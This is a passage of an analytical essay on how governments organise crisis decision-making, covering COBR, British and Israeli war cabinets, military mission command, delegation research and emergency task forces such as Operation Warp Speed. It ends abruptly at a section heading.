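COBR met over Covid-19 in January 2020, before Britain had recorded any cases. The Institute for Government counts 20 COBR meetings on the subject that year, but the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not attend the first five, in January and February. The institute notes that the Covid-19 Inquiry later criticised him for not taking the chair until March.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". The Inquiry concluded that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what those governments had done and failed to do. According to Radio Royal's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of Covid pandemic threat*, the Inquiry partly blamed "misleading assurances" from the health department and a widespread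 belief that the country was well prepared.

The assurances look like a more serious failure than the prime minister's absence. COBR had a room, a secretariat and weeks of warning, but it still depended on one department's account of its own readiness. The prime minister's attendance would probably have shown departments that the matter was urgent, but he would have heard the same assurances, and a prime minister who chairs every early meeting about a possible disaster has little time for anything else. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also underestimated the danger, although the Inquiry found that they relied too much on London to lead.

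The Inquiry also found COBR poorly suited to a crisis as long as a pandemic. *Crisis preparation in the age of long emergencies* (2023), a paper by Martin, Kan and Fink from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, had raised the same problem. Drawing on it, the Institute for Government explains that Britain designed its crisis structures for short, sharp disruptions, so people tend to focus on immediate symptoms and neglect what comes later. A committee whose members change with the agenda works well for closing roads and opening shelters, but nobody on it is responsible for asking where the country should be in six months. Homes for Ukraine suffered from the same short-term focus. The scheme quickly placed refugees with British hosts in 2022, but the government had not planned for the end of the placements, and more of the refugees came to be at risk of homelessness.

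During the pandemic, the government eventually moved to two new cabinet committees. The prime minister chaired one on strategy, and a Cabinet Office minister chaired the other, on operations. The Inquiry recommended planning for such a change before the next pandemic. The UK government (2026) replied that its plans now start with COBR and allow for a later move to a taskforce, with two such committees as the default. Officials tested parts of the taskforce in Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025. The prime minister of the day will still choose the committees, probably with little time to think about them.

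### When the centre becomes a burden

The Institute for Government has collected several sharp warnings about COBR from people who dealt with terrorist attacks. Charles Clarke, who was home secretary during the London bombings of July 2005, cautioned ministers against meetings that use up the energy of key operational people. Lord Blair, a former head of London's Metropolitan Police, objected to meetings called at "the whim of the chair". Andy Hayman, a former assistant commissioner of the force, worried about staff "running around servicing meetings" and achieving nothing. All three men had seen first-hand the work these meetings require, but their accounts are recollections, and nobody seems to have measured the hours lost.

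Reports also take time. On the sample timetable, ten departments would send in twenty reports a day, and each report might need figures from agencies, companies and councils. To limit the work, the government routes most questions for local responders through the local government ministry, which normally sends a liaison officer to work with them. The arrangement has failed if a police commander gets the same question from three departments.

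A centre can also share information well but fail to make decisions. Officials told the Institute for Government that COBR's large meetings are a poor place to work through sensitive political disagreements or question the general direction. Signs of this failure include agendas full of updates and departments sending people who have to call the office before agreeing to anything.

Prime ministers sometimes call COBR partly to show that they are in control, but the meeting can still help. George Eustice, a junior minister during the floods of 2014, recalled that it gave everyone a "kick up the backside" after the Christmas break had caught local authorities out. But it is easier to get people in a crowded room to carry out an agreed plan faster than to settle a dispute about the plan. Prime ministers tend to turn to a smaller group, such as a war cabinet, to settle disputes.

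## Replacing the full cabinet with a war cabinet

A war cabinet is a small group of ministers with final authority over a war, in place of the full cabinet. Fewer people have to agree before the government can act, and they can meet more often. Whoever sets one up has to choose how many ministers will sit on it and whether they will also run departments. Running a department keeps ministers well informed but takes up most of their time. Less visible choices include which officials and officers attend, what goes to committees instead, and who records the decisions and follows them up. Britain made these choices differently in the two world wars.

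### Inner committees, 1914 to 1916

Britain entered the First World War with a cabinet that had almost no procedure. Lord Curzon, who joined it in 1915, described it to the House of Lords in 1918 (Hansard, *HL Deb 19 June 1918 vol 30 cc239-88*). The cabinet met once or twice a week, without an agenda. A minister who wanted to raise something needed the prime minister's permission, and colleagues usually had no warning. Nobody took minutes, and the only record was the prime minister's private letter to the King. Ministers sometimes acted on decisions that their colleagues did not think the cabinet had made. By 1916 the cabinet had about 23 members, so a two-hour meeting allowed each of them roughly five minutes.

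Prime Minister Asquith gave the daily running of the war to three smaller bodies in turn: a War Council from November 1914, the Dardanelles Committee (named after the campaign against Turkey) from mid-1915, and a War Committee from November 1915. Maurice Hankey, a former marine artillery officer who had prepared the War Book, was secretary to all three. He kept formal minutes from the start, according to the historian William Philpott's *Hankey, Maurice Pascal Alers Hankey, Baron* (1914-1918-online, 2015).

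Even with these committees, by Curzon's account, any large change of policy still had to go to the full cabinet before anyone could act on it. In October 1915 a member of parliament asked whether the War Committee could decide policy without the cabinet, and whether the other ministers took responsibility for decisions without hearing the reasons. Asquith referred him to an earlier answer, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 14 October 1915 vol 74 cc1465-6* (1915).

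The question of authority helped to bring Asquith down. In early December 1916 he agreed to a small committee with full powers over the war, the plan leaked, *The Times* used it to attack him, and he resigned. His successor, David Lloyd George, held the first meeting of a new War Cabinet on 9 December. Its five members were Lloyd George, Curzon, Andrew Bonar Law, Lord Milner and Arthur Henderson. Only Bonar Law, the finance minister, ran a department, according to *David Lloyd George introduces minuted Cabinet meetings and instigates the Cabinet Office* (2016), an article on the government's history blog. The old cabinet stopped meeting, except when Lloyd George summoned all the ministers to discuss a question such as Ireland or the right to vote.

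### How the five worked

War Cabinet meetings usually began at half past eleven or noon. The heads of the army and navy reported first, which could take half an hour or the whole meeting, and the foreign secretary followed. The War Cabinet then turned to the agenda, which had a fixed time for each subject. Staff telephoned the ministers concerned a few minutes before their turn. If two ministers disagreed, each circulated a paper beforehand and brought experts to argue the case, and the War Cabinet decided between them. A typed record went out for correction the same evening.

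Hankey ran all this with ten assistant secretaries, the first officials to attend British cabinet meetings regularly. They sent each decision to the departments that had to act on it. Hankey then made sure the departments acted, according to the historian A. J. P. Taylor, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Maurice Hankey*.

The war cabinet dealt with a wide range of subjects. Archivführer Kolonialzeit, a German guide to colonial archives, lists an agenda from June 1917 with 18 items, including petrol, fertilisers, convoys and the abdication of the King of Greece. Another agenda begins with the Western Front and ends with motor cars for cabinet ministers.

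Many matters never reached the full War Cabinet. It could hand a question to one or two members in the morning, and they would meet the departments that afternoon and often settle it by nightfall. For recurring subjects, such as shipping or army pay, it set up 92 temporary committees in eighteen months. Some became standing committees. The War Priorities Committee, for example, grew out of the War Cabinet's habit of asking one member, General Smuts, to decide which department should get scarce labour and materials. The chairmen of standing committees could decide on the cabinet's behalf and chose which larger questions to refer to it. Hankey's assistants were also secretaries to the committees, so War Cabinet members received the committees' minutes in the usual form.

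By June 1918 the War Cabinet had met 525 times, including meetings of the enlarged version that sat when leaders from the British Empire were in London. It met more than 300 times in 1917 alone, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *The War* (1918), which summarised the cabinet's official report for that year.

### Small size or good procedure?

Lloyd George changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered. Curzon, who had sat in both cabinets, blamed the old one's failure partly on its size but "still more" on its lack of businesslike procedure. He was defending his own government, but a comparison of four British bodies gives his view some support.

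| Body | Members | Most members ran departments | Minutes | Final authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cabinet, until December 1916 | about 23 | Yes | No | Yes |
| War Committee, 1915–16 | 5, later 7 or 8 | Yes | Yes | Not on major policy |
| War Cabinet, from December 1916 | 5, later 6 or 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full cabinet, from late 1919 | 20 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asquith's War Committee was nearly as small as the War Cabinet and had the same secretary. Yet in the last 146 days before the change, it met 41 times and the full cabinet 18 times, 59 meetings in all. Curzon counted 146 War Cabinet meetings in the next 146 days. Being small and keeping minutes evidently did not lead to daily meetings. The new members had more time to attend because most of them had no department to run, and they could finish a subject without arguing it again before a full cabinet of 23.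 Lloyd George was also a more forceful prime minister than Asquith, and the meeting counts cannot separate his effect from that of the new system. Curzon did not say how many decisions the meetings produced.

The cabinet of 1919 is the nearest thing to a test of whether minutes help a large cabinet. Ministers kept the secretariat when the full cabinet returned, and it survived later attempts to abolish it, so they presumably found it useful even with twenty members. But that cabinet governed in peacetime, so its record can't show whether 23 ministers with good minutes could have run the war.

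The two reforms probably helped at different steps. A small group can reach agreement sooner. With 23 ministers, each could have had no more than five minutes, and a secretary could not have changed that. Minutes and follow-up help after the group has agreed, because departments learn the decision and someone asks whether they have carried it out.

### Overloaded and crowded

Lord Midleton, a former war secretary who opened the 1918 debate, complained that a body created to run the war was now governing the whole country. In recent months it had dealt with Ireland, India, the franchise and the liquor trade. It had also settled whether horse racing should continue and whether dog biscuits could contain meal. He believed that even the fastest reader among its members needed about three hours a day to read its papers.

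He wanted a second cabinet for home affairs. Curzon replied that nobody could separate home affairs from the war, and gave shipping as an example. The old war committee had to deal with shipping because ships carried troops. Ships also brought food, so the committee had to consider growing more at home, which needed ploughs. Ploughs needed steel, and the minister of munitions would then ask whether his steel should go into ploughs, aircraft or shells.

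Curzon also denied that there was any congestion. The weekly list of subjects ready for decision had averaged thirteen over the last three months, he said, and ministers usually cleared it in two or three days. If so, the committees were doing their job, but the list left out any subjects still stuck lower down. Curzon had to leave the debate early for a cabinet meeting, which the next speaker, Lord Salisbury, called "not a bad illustration" of the overwork he had in mind.

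The War Cabinet had few members, but its meetings were often large. In eighteen months, 381 non-members attended, and Curzon mentioned ten, fifteen, twenty and sometimes thirty people in the room. The busiest meetings were more crowded than those of the cabinet it had replaced. The visitors had no vote and came only for their own subject, so they slowed the final decision less than extra members would have. Salisbury, who had been called in about three times, still thought it a bad way to govern. He compared the members to judges who hear each side for ten or fifteen minutes, and preferred decisions by ministers "soaked in the work of their Departments".

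Ministers outside the War Cabinet had lost their share in general policy. The War Cabinet's report for 1917 presented this as a benefit, because it freed them from considering matters outside their own departments. The war secretary was not a member, although he alone could dismiss the army's chief of staff. Midleton pointed out that arguments at meetings the war secretary had not attended might force him to decide whether to keep the chief of staff, his main adviser. Curzon thought that the war secretary had been present whenever he was entitled to give an opinion, but would not swear to it. The change also took up time, because heads of departments no longer met each other in cabinet, and disputes they might have settled among themselves went up to the War Cabinet.

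The Spectator (1918) had reached a similar view that March. The departments still quarrelled, it wrote, "only they no longer have the pleasure of quarrelling inside the Cabinet". It thought that the new system had not been proven better, and that no system could cope if a government took on too much. In June, Curzon listed his government's achievements, including four million more acres under cultivation, but this did not prove the new system better, because he could not show what the old one would have achieved with the same powers.

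### Passchendaele and the convoys

The War Cabinet's most disputed military decision was to let Field Marshal Haig launch the Passchendaele offensive in Flanders in the summer of 1917. Ministers did not rush the decision. In June a committee of War Cabinet members questioned Haig and the chief of staff, General Robertson, and Lloyd George openly doubted the plan. The War Cabinet still approved it in July. By November the army had advanced a few miles, and about a quarter of a million British and Empire soldiers were killed, wounded or missing.

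Ministers had time, papers and minutes, but they had no alternative plan that their own generals would support, and they did not feel able to overrule them. Curzon meant it as praise when he told the Lords in 1918 that he doubted whether any British government had ever deferred more to its military advisers.

The decision that same year to sail merchant ships in convoys protected by warships went better. German submarines were sinking so many ships that Britain risked running short of food, but the Admiralty was reluctant to try convoys. According to *Maurice Hankey* (2012), another article on the government's history blog, some junior naval officers took their concerns to Hankey, who gave Lloyd George a paper based on them. After the navy adopted convoys, losses fell sharply. Because the secretary was willing to go around a department, ministers had heard from experts who disagreed with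 their own superiors.

Relying on that is risky. Taylor thought Hankey was tempted to exceed his role by making his own proposals, particularly on strategy. In December 1914 Hankey had written one of several papers that turned the government's attention towards Turkey, and so towards the failed Dardanelles campaign.

### The Haldane Committee's verdict

In 1917 the government asked a committee under Lord Haldane, a former war secretary, to study how to divide the government's work. The Machinery of Government Committee (1918) quoted the War Cabinet's view that a cabinet of all the departmental ministers had been "far too unwieldy" for running the war. But it recommended a cabinet of ten members, or at most twelve, rather than keeping a cabinet of five.

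Most of its other advice on the cabinet concerned procedure. Papers Past's *The State Machine*, a 1919 newspaper summary, reports that the committee wanted the cabinet to meet often, receive information in a convenient form and have a systematic way of making sure departments carried out its decisions. The committee also wanted to make the secretariat permanent. It asked the cabinet to consult every minister whose work a decision would affect, which looks like a response to the complaints of 1918.

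The committee arrived at twelve by counting the main functions of government and giving each a senior minister, according to the official war history on ibiblio. Politicians adopted the secretariat but ignored the number, and within a year of the armistice the cabinet again had twenty or more members. A cabinet seat is a reward as well as a job, and every department wants its minister to have one.

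### Churchill's two committees

Churchill also started with a War Cabinet of five when he became prime minister in May 1940, and it had eight members by the autumn. Only one of the first five, the foreign secretary, ran a large department. The main difference from 1916 was that two strong committees took over whole classes of decision from the War Cabinet early on. Lloyd George's government had built up its committees case by case. Eighteen months in, Curzon announced a committee on home affairs that had not yet met.

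The Defence Committee dealt with the fighting. According to the National Archives, Churchill chaired its operations panel, where the three service ministers sat with the chiefs of staff, the professional heads of the navy, army and air force. A separate panel handled supply. The Lord President's Committee settled most economic and domestic questions that involved more than one department. Sir John Anderson, a former civil servant, chaired it from October 1940, and the War Cabinet saw mainly the questions it could not resolve. This committee was close to the home cabinet that Curzon had called impossible. It could work because Anderson also sat in the War Cabinet and could tell when a domestic issue, such as coal, had begun to affect the war.

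The arrangement gave one man a great deal of work. Churchill (1949), in *The Second World War*, recalls that he was prime minister, minister of defence and leader of the House of Commons at once, though his deputy, Clement Attlee, did the daily work in the Commons. The arrangement also weakened the check on Churchill's military decisions, since he chaired both the committee that made them and the cabinet that might have questioned them. Hankey, by then a minister, attacked Churchill's methods in the winter of 1941–42 and argued that long-range bombers should protect Atlantic convoys instead of bombing the Continent. Churchill dismissed him in March 1942.

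### Israel, 2023–24

Israel's war cabinet had only three full members, mostly for political reasons. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Benny Gantz, an opposition leader and former army chief, agreed to join Benjamin Netanyahu's government. He demanded a small body to steer the war, partly to sideline far-right ministers, according to ABC News' *Netanyahu dissolves influential war Cabinet after key partner bolted from government*. The full members were Netanyahu, Gantz and the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, joined by a few observers. The war cabinet was smaller than the security cabinet, which was smaller than the full cabinet, and it left out the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, and the national security minister, Itamar Ben-Gvir (Jewish Insider, 2024).

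A war cabinet of three can meet at almost any hour, but its members still have to agree. Gantz resigned from Israel's on 9 June 2024 over what he called the lack of a strategy for the war, according to the BBC's *Israeli PM scraps war cabinet after key departures* (2024). Ben-Gvir asked for a place, and Netanyahu dissolved the body a week after Gantz resigned. Hürriyet Daily News' *Netanyahu dissolves Israeli war cabinet* reported that he was then expected to consult a small group informally and take its conclusions to the security cabinet for approval. This resembled Asquith's system of 1916, in which a second round of argument followed the first. ABC News' *Netanyahu dissolved his war Cabinet. How will that affect cease-fire efforts?* pointed out that relying on the larger body could also give Netanyahu cover to put off a decision on a ceasefire.

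British politicians have argued about the same trade-off in peacetime. In 2024 a commission set up by the Institute for Government proposed a small executive committee of the cabinet for the biggest decisions. Two former prime ministers, John Major and Gordon Brown, objected that an official group would irritate the ministers it left out. White, the commission's chair, replies in *There is emerging consensus about how to fix the broken centre* that prime ministers make their biggest decisions in small groups anyway, and that an official group would at least have proper papers and a secretariat. She is probably right about the papers, but Gantz's departure suggests that Major and Brown also have a point, because a war cabinet set up to keep some ministers out lasts only as long as the deal that created it.

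## Delegating decisions through mission command

A war cabinet can agree faster than a full cabinet, but every matter it keeps still has to wait for the same few people. Delegation lets others decide some of those matters. Armies have developed the most detailed method for doing this, mission command, in which superiors state the purpose of a task and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The U.S. Army's current doctrine manual, *Mission Command* (2019), justifies the method partly on the grounds that no single person can keep up with all the decisions combat requires, and that people on the spot often understand the situation better than their superiors do.

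### From Jena to the US Army

Prussia began to rethink how it commanded its army after Napoleon crushed its forces at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke (uncle of the Moltke who refused to send the German army east in 1914) became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. He believed that commanders should issue only the most essential orders, naming the objective and each unit's mission, and leave the tactics to subordinates. He wrote that a commander who kept intervening took on other people's work until he had more than he could do. The German army added this approach to its regulations in 1888, and it became known as Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics".

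The US Army put "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, into its operations manual in 1982. According to *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026), the term "mission command" entered the army's doctrine in 2003. The army later used the term for a philosophy, a set of staff tasks and the supporting computer systems, which caused confusion. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) explains that the 2019 revision limited the term to the army's approach to command.

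Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* describes how historians dispute much of the German history. Robert Citino sees an unbroken tradition from the 17th century to 1945. Stephan Leistenschneider, who wrote the first truly scholarly study of the subject, thinks the reforms after Jena were only a starting point. He dates the real beginning to December 1858, when Prussia's regent, Prince William, ordered generals to stop their fellow commanders from intervening too early in subordinates' work. The word Auftragstaktik appeared only in the 1890s, and officers argued about the idea well into the next century. Its opponents feared that complicated infantry attacks would fall apart if every officer chose his own way of carrying them out.

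Mission command was also practised less consistently than its reputation suggests. Marco Sigg studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels, because radio and commanders who led from the front left little need for it. A training document from 1944 put adherence to orders at 95% and deviation at 5%. Senior generals, by contrast, acted with great freedom, and some justified operations they had chosen themselves as obedience to an order "to destroy the enemy". Sigg's divisions were mostly on the defensive in the east, so others may have behaved differently. But his findings should concern governments, which also delegate to ambitious people with large organisations behind them.

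### What the doctrine requires

The US Army lists seven principles.

| Principle | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Competence | Everyone trains for the task, and commanders keep assessing how well their subordinates can do it |
| Mutual trust | Subordinates can rely on their commander to back them, and the commander can rely on their skill |
| Shared understanding | People have the same picture of the situation and use the same professional language |
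| Commander's intent | The commander states briefly what the operation is for and how things should stand at the end |
| Mission orders | Orders give the result to achieve and leave out the method |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits, then act within the intent and report what they did |
| Risk acceptance | Commanders act without waiting for perfect information, but do not gamble |

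Under this doctrine, subordinates have a duty to act when their orders no longer make sense. If there is time, they should first tell the commander what has changed and what they recommend. If they are unsure whether they have time to ask, and an opportunity is about to pass, they should act. The commander remains responsible for the result, so a minister who delegates would still have to answer for it in parliament.

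### Writing an intent statement

Commanders should write their own intent, in a paragraph short enough for people two levels down to remember. Many write too much. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 American intent statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander's long statement mostly told each unit where to go and whom to fight. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, he replied that if the battalion got it wrong, another force would not be able to get through. This reply was probably a better guide than the statement, because it gave the battalion a reason for its task that would still hold if the plan changed.

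A civilian version can be just as short. Suppose contamination has made a city's tap water unsafe, and a minister puts a regional coordinator in charge of the response. The minister might write:

> Keep people in the city from falling ill until the tap water is safe. Every household must be able to collect drinking water within a short walk by tonight. Hospitals come first and must never run short. We are finished when tests have come back clean for three days and the collection points have closed. You may spend up to £5 million, use any public building and change any part of the plan. Do not take water from neighbouring areas without their agreement. Ask me before you evacuate a hospital, shut off the mains or tell the public that the water is safe.

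The first sentence gives the purpose. The end state is three days of clean tests and closed collection points, so the coordinator can see when to stop. The statement then sets limits on money and on other areas' water, and lists three decisions that she must refer upwards. Moving very sick patients can kill some of them, closing the mains could leave firefighters without water, and a mistaken all-clear could make people ill before anyone can correct it. An army order would normally put the spending limits and reserved decisions outside the intent paragraph, but a coordinator working with several agencies needs them in one place.

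Suppose lorries can't reach a school that the plan names as a collection point. If the coordinator had only a list of schools, she would have to ring the ministry and wait. With this statement, she can move the collection point to a supermarket car park and report the change later. If a hospital then runs low, she can divert a lorry meant for households, because the minister has said which need comes first. The officials choosing evacuees from Kabul had no such ranking.

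### Formal and real authority

In a 1997 article, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained the trade-off in delegation by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on information. A minister who signs forty submissions in an evening has formal authority over all of them, but officials have real authority over those the minister has no time to understand.

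A simplified version of their model shows how much a minister gives up by delegating. Let E be the chance that the minister works out which option is best for the minister, and e the chance that an official works out which option is best for the official. The two agree with probability a, and otherwise the official's choice is worth nothing to the minister. Whoever does not understand the matter accepts the other's proposal. The minister's chance of a good outcome is then:

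if the minister keeps the decision: E + (1 − E) × e × a

if the official decides: e × a + (1 − e) × E

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves E × e × (1 − a), the chance that the minister and the official both understand the matter and want different things. The right to decide changes the outcome only in that case. Suppose the official understands half of all matters, and the two agree on 80% of all matters. If the minister understands 60% of matters, delegating lowers the share of good outcomes from 76% to 70%. If the minister is so overloaded as to understand only 10%, delegating lowers it by just one percentage point.

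Delegation can more than make up for this loss, because officials have more reason to study a question when nobody is likely to overrule them. If the official comes to understand 90% of matters instead of 50%, the attentive minister gets good outcomes 78% of the time, slightly more often than by keeping the decisions. An overloaded minister already seldom overrules anyone, so delegating may raise officials' effort less. But it still removes the wait for a signature, a delay the model leaves out.

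The model also treats each decision separately, but one unit's choice can spoil another's. In Israel's 1956 campaign in Sinai, Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, gave his commanders great independence. He described orders that amounted to a destination, a route and a 48-hour deadline. Once, a whole brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed this on a lack of strong central control.

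### Do subordinates read the intent correctly?

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, tested this in the 1990s with four active battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order for a defensive battle and had a week to write his own order, including his intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs. Shattuck then gave all the commanders two invented reports from the battlefield. In one, the company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, it had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what he expected each of his company commanders to do, and Shattuck compared this with what the company commanders chose.

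In the test, 16 company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these (53%) matched their intent. Three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. Another three differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but he accepted them because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Without these six, 11 decisions (34%) matched.

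The lower figure may be too harsh, because subordinates under mission command are meant to achieve the purpose, not guess their superior's exact solution. The three accepted alternatives could reasonably count as successes, which would bring the total to 14 out of 32, or 44%. Most decisions still failed to match, although every intent statement contained enough information to guide a good response. The sample is small, and the officers worked on paper, so they didn't face the pressure of battle but also couldn't ask questions by radio.

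Company commanders who matched their superior's intent had gone back to the written statement of it and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who did not match it generally had not referred to the statement. Some waited for more information, and others kept to their assigned task after events elsewhere had made it less important. Success was not clearly linked to how long the commanders had worked together, which ranged from a week to 21 months.

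Shattuck turned his test into a training exercise that needs little more than a video camera. The commander and subordinates separately respond to the same invented reports, then watch the recordings together and discuss where they differ. Ministries could do the same before a crisis with the officials they plan to delegate to.

### Evidence from civil services

The best evidence on delegation in civilian government comes from an experiment on routine purchasing in Punjab, Pakistan. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 600 officials who buy supplies for public offices in 26 districts. Working with the Punjab government, the researchers shifted authority from the monitors who approve purchases to the officials who make them, and also tested performance pay. Greater autonomy alone cut prices by 9% without reducing quality.

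Delegating saved more where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, which fits the idea of a bottleneck. Bandiera and colleagues also found that performance pay had little effect, except where the monitor did not cause delays. However, the experiment measured prices in ordinary times, not the speed of decisions in an emergency.

*Autonomy – not rules – may be a government's best weapon in the fight against corruption*, the researchers' summary on VoxDev, suggests replacing much of the checking before purchases with rigorous audits afterwards. It also warns that greater freedom could attract dishonest people to purchasing jobs. Later audits suit purchasing because an overpriced order does limited harm before someone finds it.

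*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) compared independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with a survey of management in the 63 organisations responsible for them. Projects were more likely to be completed where officials had more autonomy, and less likely where organisations made more use of incentives and monitoring. These are correlations, and part of the effect could run the other way, because politicians may leave successful organisations alone and watch troubled ones more closely. But the study covers far more kinds of work than the Punjab experiment.

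### The Coast Guard after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. The US Coast Guard rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people, while much of the rest of the federal response was slow. The Coast Guard had moved helicopters, boats and crews out of the storm's path and sent them in behind it. The storm had knocked out much of the region's communications, so pilots and boat crews often had to decide for themselves where to search and whom to pick up first. Coast Guard doctrine already called for this kind of initiative.

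Delegation probably contributed to this success, but the Coast Guard also had an easier task to delegate. Its crews rescue people all year round with their own aircraft and boats, so they already understood the purpose of the work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which took much of the blame for the slow response, depended largely on resources that belonged to states, contractors and other federal agencies, so telling its staff to use their initiative would not have given them the buses they needed.

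A committee of the House of Representatives praised the rescuers but found that the Coast Guard, the military and other rescue teams had coordinated poorly. Some teams lifted people off roofs and left them on dry stretches of highway, where they waited in the heat without enough food or water. It made sense for each crew to return for the next family, but nobody had arranged enough transport from the highway. The gap would have been easier to notice if the stated intent had been to get people to shelter with food and water, though someone above the crews would still have had to find the buses.

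### Doctrine and habit

The US Army's experience suggests that mission command is easier to adopt as doctrine than to practise. Eitan Shamir, an Israeli scholar of military command, argues that the army adopted it officially but used it much less successfully in operations. He blames an older American habit of running armies like corporations, with an emphasis on measurement, standard procedure and control from above. Officers who had built their careers in that system could learn the terms of mission command without changing how they worked.

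The army can point to counterexamples. In 2003 an armoured force drove into Baghdad in raids known as "thunder runs". David Perkins, who commanded a brigade there, credits their success to superiors who gave a clear intent and accepted the risk. Perkins was not a neutral source, and one successful operation does not show how the army usually behaves. But General Stephen Townsend, when he was in charge of the army's training and doctrine, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*.

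The problem seems to be worst at home bases. Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels, reviewed 52 papers on mission command by students at the Army War College. In War Room, the college's online journal, they describe leaders who give subordinates wide latitude in the field but require too many approvals at home, where even a soldier's holiday trip can need a risk worksheet. In their view, when something goes wrong, the army tends to add a checklist and make the whole chain of command approve similar cases. Leaders find it harder to interfere with units spread over miles. A government department is physically much more like a home base, with the minister a short walk from the officials, so civilian delegation may need more deliberate protection than military delegation.

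Better communications can make interference easier in the field too. Berntsen and colleagues scored the effects of new technology on US forces between 1989 and 1993. Equipment that helped small units navigate or fight at night mostly supported mission command, but network-level systems were associated with less trust between levels of command. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they fit Sigg's findings about radio and Gates's complaint about White House calls to commanders in the field.

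### Decisions to keep at the top

Leaders should keep a decision for themselves when nobody could undo a mistake in time. The Punjab officials could safely buy first and face an audit later because the government could learn from a bad purchase and do better on the next. An audit cannot bring back a patient who died during an evacuation or undo an attack on another country. A wrong choice may be no more likely in such cases, but the superior cannot correct it. Ministers can still make some of these decisions in advance if they can define precisely enough the conditions that should trigger action.

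Central control is also useful when one group's decisions strongly affect others. The US Army tightens control for operations that need many units to act together within a short time, such as landing troops by helicopter, and relaxes it for a pursuit. In civilian crises, these effects can be harder to see. In the spring of 2020, American states bid against one another for scarce masks and ventilators. Each governor had good reason to buy, but together they drove up prices, and the equipment did not necessarily go where patients needed it most. A central buyer could have avoided the bidding but might have become a bottleneck.

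Delegating to untrained people is unsafe even when the task looks simple, and a government can do it unintentionally. In the Kabul evacuation, ministers kept formal authority, but junior officials new to Afghanistan in practice decided most of the cases they sorted. Leaders can start new subordinates, or AI systems, on cases where errors do little harm, and give them more authority as they prove reliable. A sudden crisis may leave no time for this, which is a good reason to train people beforehand.

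The US Army has a useful method for decisions that are risky but can wait an hour. Subordinates report what they intend to do, then go ahead unless the commander forbids it. In government, a minister who agrees would not need to reply. The method only provides a check if the minister reads the messages, so officials should save it for the few decisions that deserve a second look.

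## Setting up an emergency task force

Leaders can delegate a whole problem, as well as single decisions, by setting up an emergency task force. This is a temporary body with one goal, its own leadership and special authority, and it works outside normal departmental routines. The arrangement resembles Galbraith's self-contained task, in which one unit has everything it needs for the job. The best-known recent examples of such task forces are the American and British Covid-19 vaccine programmes. Both countries began vaccinating people within a year of their first case.

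The two programmes went through similar steps, roughly in this order.

1. Choose one goal that an outsider can measure. People from different agencies can then settle many small questions by asking which answer gets them there sooner.
2. Appoint a leader with direct access to the head of government. Departments give way faster when they know whom the leader can call.
3. Commit the money early, before anyone knows what will work, so that the leader need not return for approval at every stage.
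4. Borrow legal powers. A task force usually has none of its own, so it needs departments that can sign contracts quickly or move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.
5. Mix the team, combining people who know the industry with officials who know how to get things through government.
6. Place several bets at once, and expect some to fail.
7. Set an end date and decide who takes over. Britain's taskforce eventually passed its functions to a health agency and the business department, as a witness statement by Jones (2025), a senior science official, records.

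### Operation Warp Speed, May to December 2020

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defence departments. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the goal as 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Later accounts interpret this goal differently. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the target as at least one vaccine ready to make and distribute at scale by the end of 2020. *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, by Robertson and Wu (2023), describes it as distributing all 300 million doses by January. Warp Speed roughly met the target as the Institute describes it, but fell far short of distributing 300 million doses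 by January.

Two people led it. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, judged the science, and Gustave Perna, a four-star general who had run army logistics, handled supplies and transport. A board of officials from the White House and several departments oversaw them. The board reported to Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser, who reported to the president. According to the Institute for Progress, the board could make decisions without White House clearance, so Kushner's access to the president was mainly useful for overcoming resistance elsewhere.

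Each vaccine had its own coordination team, with specialists from industry and the agencies. If a factory needed a foreign engineer to install a machine, for example, the company told its team, which asked the State Department to hurry the visa. Every agency except the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had to tell the team leader before it contacted the manufacturer. Warp Speed also posted officers inside the factories to report problems. Its leaders discouraged people from mentioning their home agency in meetings.

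### Choosing the vaccines

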